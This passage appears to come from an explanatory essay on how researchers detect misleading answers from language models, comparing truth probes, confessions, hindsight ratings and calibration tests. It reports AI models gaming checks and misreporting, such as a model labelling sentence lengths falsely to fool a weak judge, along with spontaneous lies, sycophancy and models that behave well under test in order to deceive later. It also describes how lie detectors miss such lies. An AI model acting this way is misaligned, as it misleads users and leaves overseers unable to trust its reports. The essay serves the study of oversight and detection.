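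Telling models to lie gives researchers many examples cheaply, but the probe may learn to recognise the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out how misleading this can be. Suppose half the prompts ask for honesty and half for deception, and the model lies at rate *d*<sub>h</sub> under the first and *d*<sub>d</sub> under the second. A probe that reads only the instruction will then agree with the truth about lying at a rate of

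$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big].$$

Suppose a model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 80% of the time when told to deceive. A probe that detects only which instruction the model was given will look 85% accurate at detecting lies if the two instructions are equally common in the test. It will be useless on a model that misleads people without being told to.

The lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and 2% from one with 70 billion, at the threshold in use. Its AUROCs on the two models were 94% and 98%, but these high scores were due to lies that the prompt had asked for. The paper doesn't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle. They may also include statements that the model didn't encode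 as false, which no detector of this kind should be expected to flag.

All these problems get worse for deception that approval training produces by accident. It occurs without a prompt or trigger to elicit it, and the model may not represent the correct answer. But Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure sycophancy from behaviour alone and change the training to reduce it. They want detectors mainly for models that would behave well during tests in order to deceive people later. A model that misleads out of habit has no such plan, though selection can still produce a habit of behaving well during tests, as it did in Ofria's organisms.

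### Four routes and four checks

The table compares how four tests handle each of the four routes to a misleading answer. The tests are a probe for deceptive intent, a probe for truth, a question to the model, and a check of the claim against the facts. The table optimistically assumes that the probes work as intended.

| Route | Probe for intent | Probe for truth | Asking the model | Checking the world |
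|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth encoded and overridden | Fires if the model aims to mislead | Fires | Works if the model has no reason to keep lying | Works |
| Truth encoded and ignored | Silent | Fires if the truth is active at the time | Often works | Works |
| False belief replaces the truth | Silent | Reads "true" | Repeats the falsehood | Works |
| Truth never computed | Silent | No verdict | May work, or produce another guess | Works |

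A probe for intent to deceive is useful in the fewest cases. It should react to the seller who heard the grinding, because he wants the buyer to believe something false. It might miss a model that overrides the truth by reflex, as the model that summarised loan applications may have done. A probe that works correctly should not react to the other three sellers. The one who doesn't care isn't trying to change what the buyer believes, the one who has talked himself into the claim thinks he is informing the buyer, and the one who repeats the pitch has never thought about it. This could explain why the probe in Wen and colleagues' experiment failed, though that probe had other faults.

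A truth probe can work in more cases because it looks for the fact and doesn't need a plan to deceive. When a model overrides the truth, its activations contain the truth, and the probe can compare it with the claim. When a model ignores the truth, the probe works only if the model has retrieved the truth by the time the probe reads its activations. The shopping assistant had the product list in its prompt, but it could have praised a vacuum cleaner without retrieving the line about the filter. After a false belief has replaced the truth, a working probe will classify the false claim as true, as ordinary truth probes did with Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts. If the model never computed the truth, the probe will still output a score, but the score won't be evidence of whether the claim is true.

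Asking a model for the truth works best outside the conversation that produced the falsehood. A model that overrides the truth to please a user may well answer correctly in a new conversation, where it has nobody to agree with. But if it has a goal that depends on the lie, it can lie again. A model that ignores the truth has no reason to hide it, so it will often state the fact when asked a neutral question, as the shopping assistant did when given a multiple-choice question. It may still try to please the user if the question's wording suggests which answer they want.

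A model that has acquired a false belief will repeat the falsehood sincerely. A model that never computed the truth might work it out when asked, especially if it has time to reason. Otherwise it will guess, and asking several times can expose this only if the guesses vary, as they did in the game with the secret number.

Checking the claim against the world works however the claim came about, because the gearbox is in the same condition whatever the seller thinks. But the check doesn't reveal how the claim came about, and it may be expensive or impossible. It can also miss paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. Every statement about a vacuum cleaner may check out, so the checker has to ask separately whether the customer got what she wanted.

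### Can a model confess to what it doesn't know?

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more systematic way of asking. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after each answer on which instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed them, and what it was unsure about. A separate reward model scored the report only for honesty. The report's score never affected the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating did not lower that reward.

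In one task, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after them whether or not the counts were right, which helped it fool a weak model judging its work. In its confession, it said it had not met the requirement. As training went on, the weak judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all the failures.

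Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a judge that the model can fool might still reward honesty. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes 10% of the time, while cheating fools the judge 50% of the time, so cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, denying the cheating might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model can instead admit it and point to the evidence. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than denying it.

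The argument assumes that the model knows what it did. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise found that a model is less likely to confess when it was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. Confessions therefore seem to work on the first two routes and fail on the other two.

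OpenAI's headline figure is 4.4%, the average rate at which the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. As worded, this is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. If the model had broken instructions in 22% of answers (an invented figure), it would have failed to confess a fifth of its violations. A test made up of mistakes that the model can't recognise would give a much worse result. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept and did not train at large scale.

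Confession could still help with some answers whose truth the model never computed, because the model can report how it produced a claim without representing the claim as false. For example, "I gave this figure without checking it" would be honest and useful. The reports already have a place for uncertainties, but OpenAI doesn't say how often such admissions appear there when the model hadn't detected its error. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

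### Checks that don't depend on what the model encodes

A buyer can take a car to a mechanic, or wait and see whether it breaks down, without knowing whether the seller believes it is sound. Developers can similarly check a model's claims against other evidence, or wait and see whether they turn out to be true, and both methods work equally well whether or not the model is lying.

The most direct approach is to give raters more time or use better-qualified ones. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for a passage that takes about a quarter of an hour to read. The passages came from QuALITY, a dataset created by Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people who could read everything answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, while people under tight time limits could answer only about half. Wen and colleagues' raters might not have reached 93.5% with more time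 because, unlike Pang's participants, they were judging persuasive arguments for wrong answers, which might mislead even careful readers. It would still be surprising if they had stayed worse than chance.

Careful checking takes a lot of time, but developers can limit it to a sample. If raters spend three minutes on each of 10,000 answers, the work takes 500 hours. Spending another 20 minutes on each of 500 randomly chosen answers adds 167 hours. This sample is enough to estimate how often quick raters approve wrong answers and which kinds of answer fool them. Checking it won't correct the other 9,500 rewards, and it fails where even experts make the same mistake as the raters.

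Another option is to ask for the rating after people have seen what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant this way. A customer who rates the conversation immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's words can make that prediction too hopeful. In their method, hindsight simulation, the simulated customer first makes a choice and then learns whether the product met the requirement. The assistant can still talk the customer into a bad purchase, but the customer knows the result when giving the rating.

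Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice they tested, using Llama-3.1-70B in place of human raters. They then had 200 people shop with an assistant trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
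| Value of the customer's choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 if the customer buys a product without the required feature, 0 if they buy nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Customers rated the two assistants about equally at first and could tell them apart only once they knew the outcome, but nobody had to find out what either assistant encoded. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. It raised the average score on a set of tests for made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, whereas the score after training on immediate ratings was 0.43.

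The method has a gap, because customers who bought nothing learned nothing more. If the assistant had wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they would have missed a good purchase and never found out. Shopping is also an easy case, since the researchers had the full list of features and could reveal the outcome at once. Advice about a pension or a course of treatment may take years to prove right or wrong. Liang and colleagues propose simulating such outcomes. They argue that the simulator's errors are harmless in one respect, because the assistant can't influence them if the simulator isn't given the conversation. That removes the incentive to flatter, but a simulator that is wrong about pensions will still reward bad pension advice.

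Calibration tests compare how sure a model says it is with how often it is right. Suppose a model says it is 90% sure of each of 200 claims, and 130 of them, or 65%, turn out to be true. It overclaimed by roughly 25 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The test doesn't depend on whether the model encoded each claim as true, so it would have caught the triggered models that were confident in their false answers. It takes fairly little work if researchers already have questions with known answers.

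There is some evidence that training of this kind damages calibration. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the model's confidence on a set of exam questions closely matched its accuracy before the training that included RLHF, and much less closely afterwards. But calibration is measured across many answers, so it can't identify which ones are false. A model can also pass a calibration test by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. Readers respond to tone as well as numbers, so researchers should also ask readers how sure each answer sounds and compare those ratings with whether the answer is true.

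The best test for the question of whether approval training makes a model mislead people is to compare raters' errors before and after it, as Wen and colleagues did. Let *a* be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, *T* the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and *F* the share of wrong outputs that they approve, which is the false positive rate. Overall approval is

$$A = aT + (1 - a)F.$$

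If half of a model's outputs are correct, and raters approve 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, overall approval is 55%. If training raises only *F*, the approval rate for wrong outputs, to 60%, overall approval rises to 65%. Developers who track only approval will count this as progress, even though the model is no more accurate.

This test needs both versions of the model to answer the same problems, which must have known answers, and raters who don't know which version they are judging. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *F* from 40% to 50%, researchers need just under 400 independent judgements of wrong outputs from each version. To detect a rise from 41% to 65%, as on Wen and colleagues' reading questions, they need about 65. A second model trained on true correctness makes a useful comparison, because any training might change how convincing a model's mistakes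 are.

Researchers can use a rise in *F* to choose which answers to examine, though it doesn't show what the model encodes. They can start with the wrong answers that newly fooled raters and ask the model the same questions in fresh conversations, with all the information it had before. If it now answers correctly, it may have encoded the correct answers the first time, and a truth probe is worth trying on the original answers. If it makes the same mistakes, a probe will probably find nothing that contradicts them, and the developers will have to get the truth from another source.
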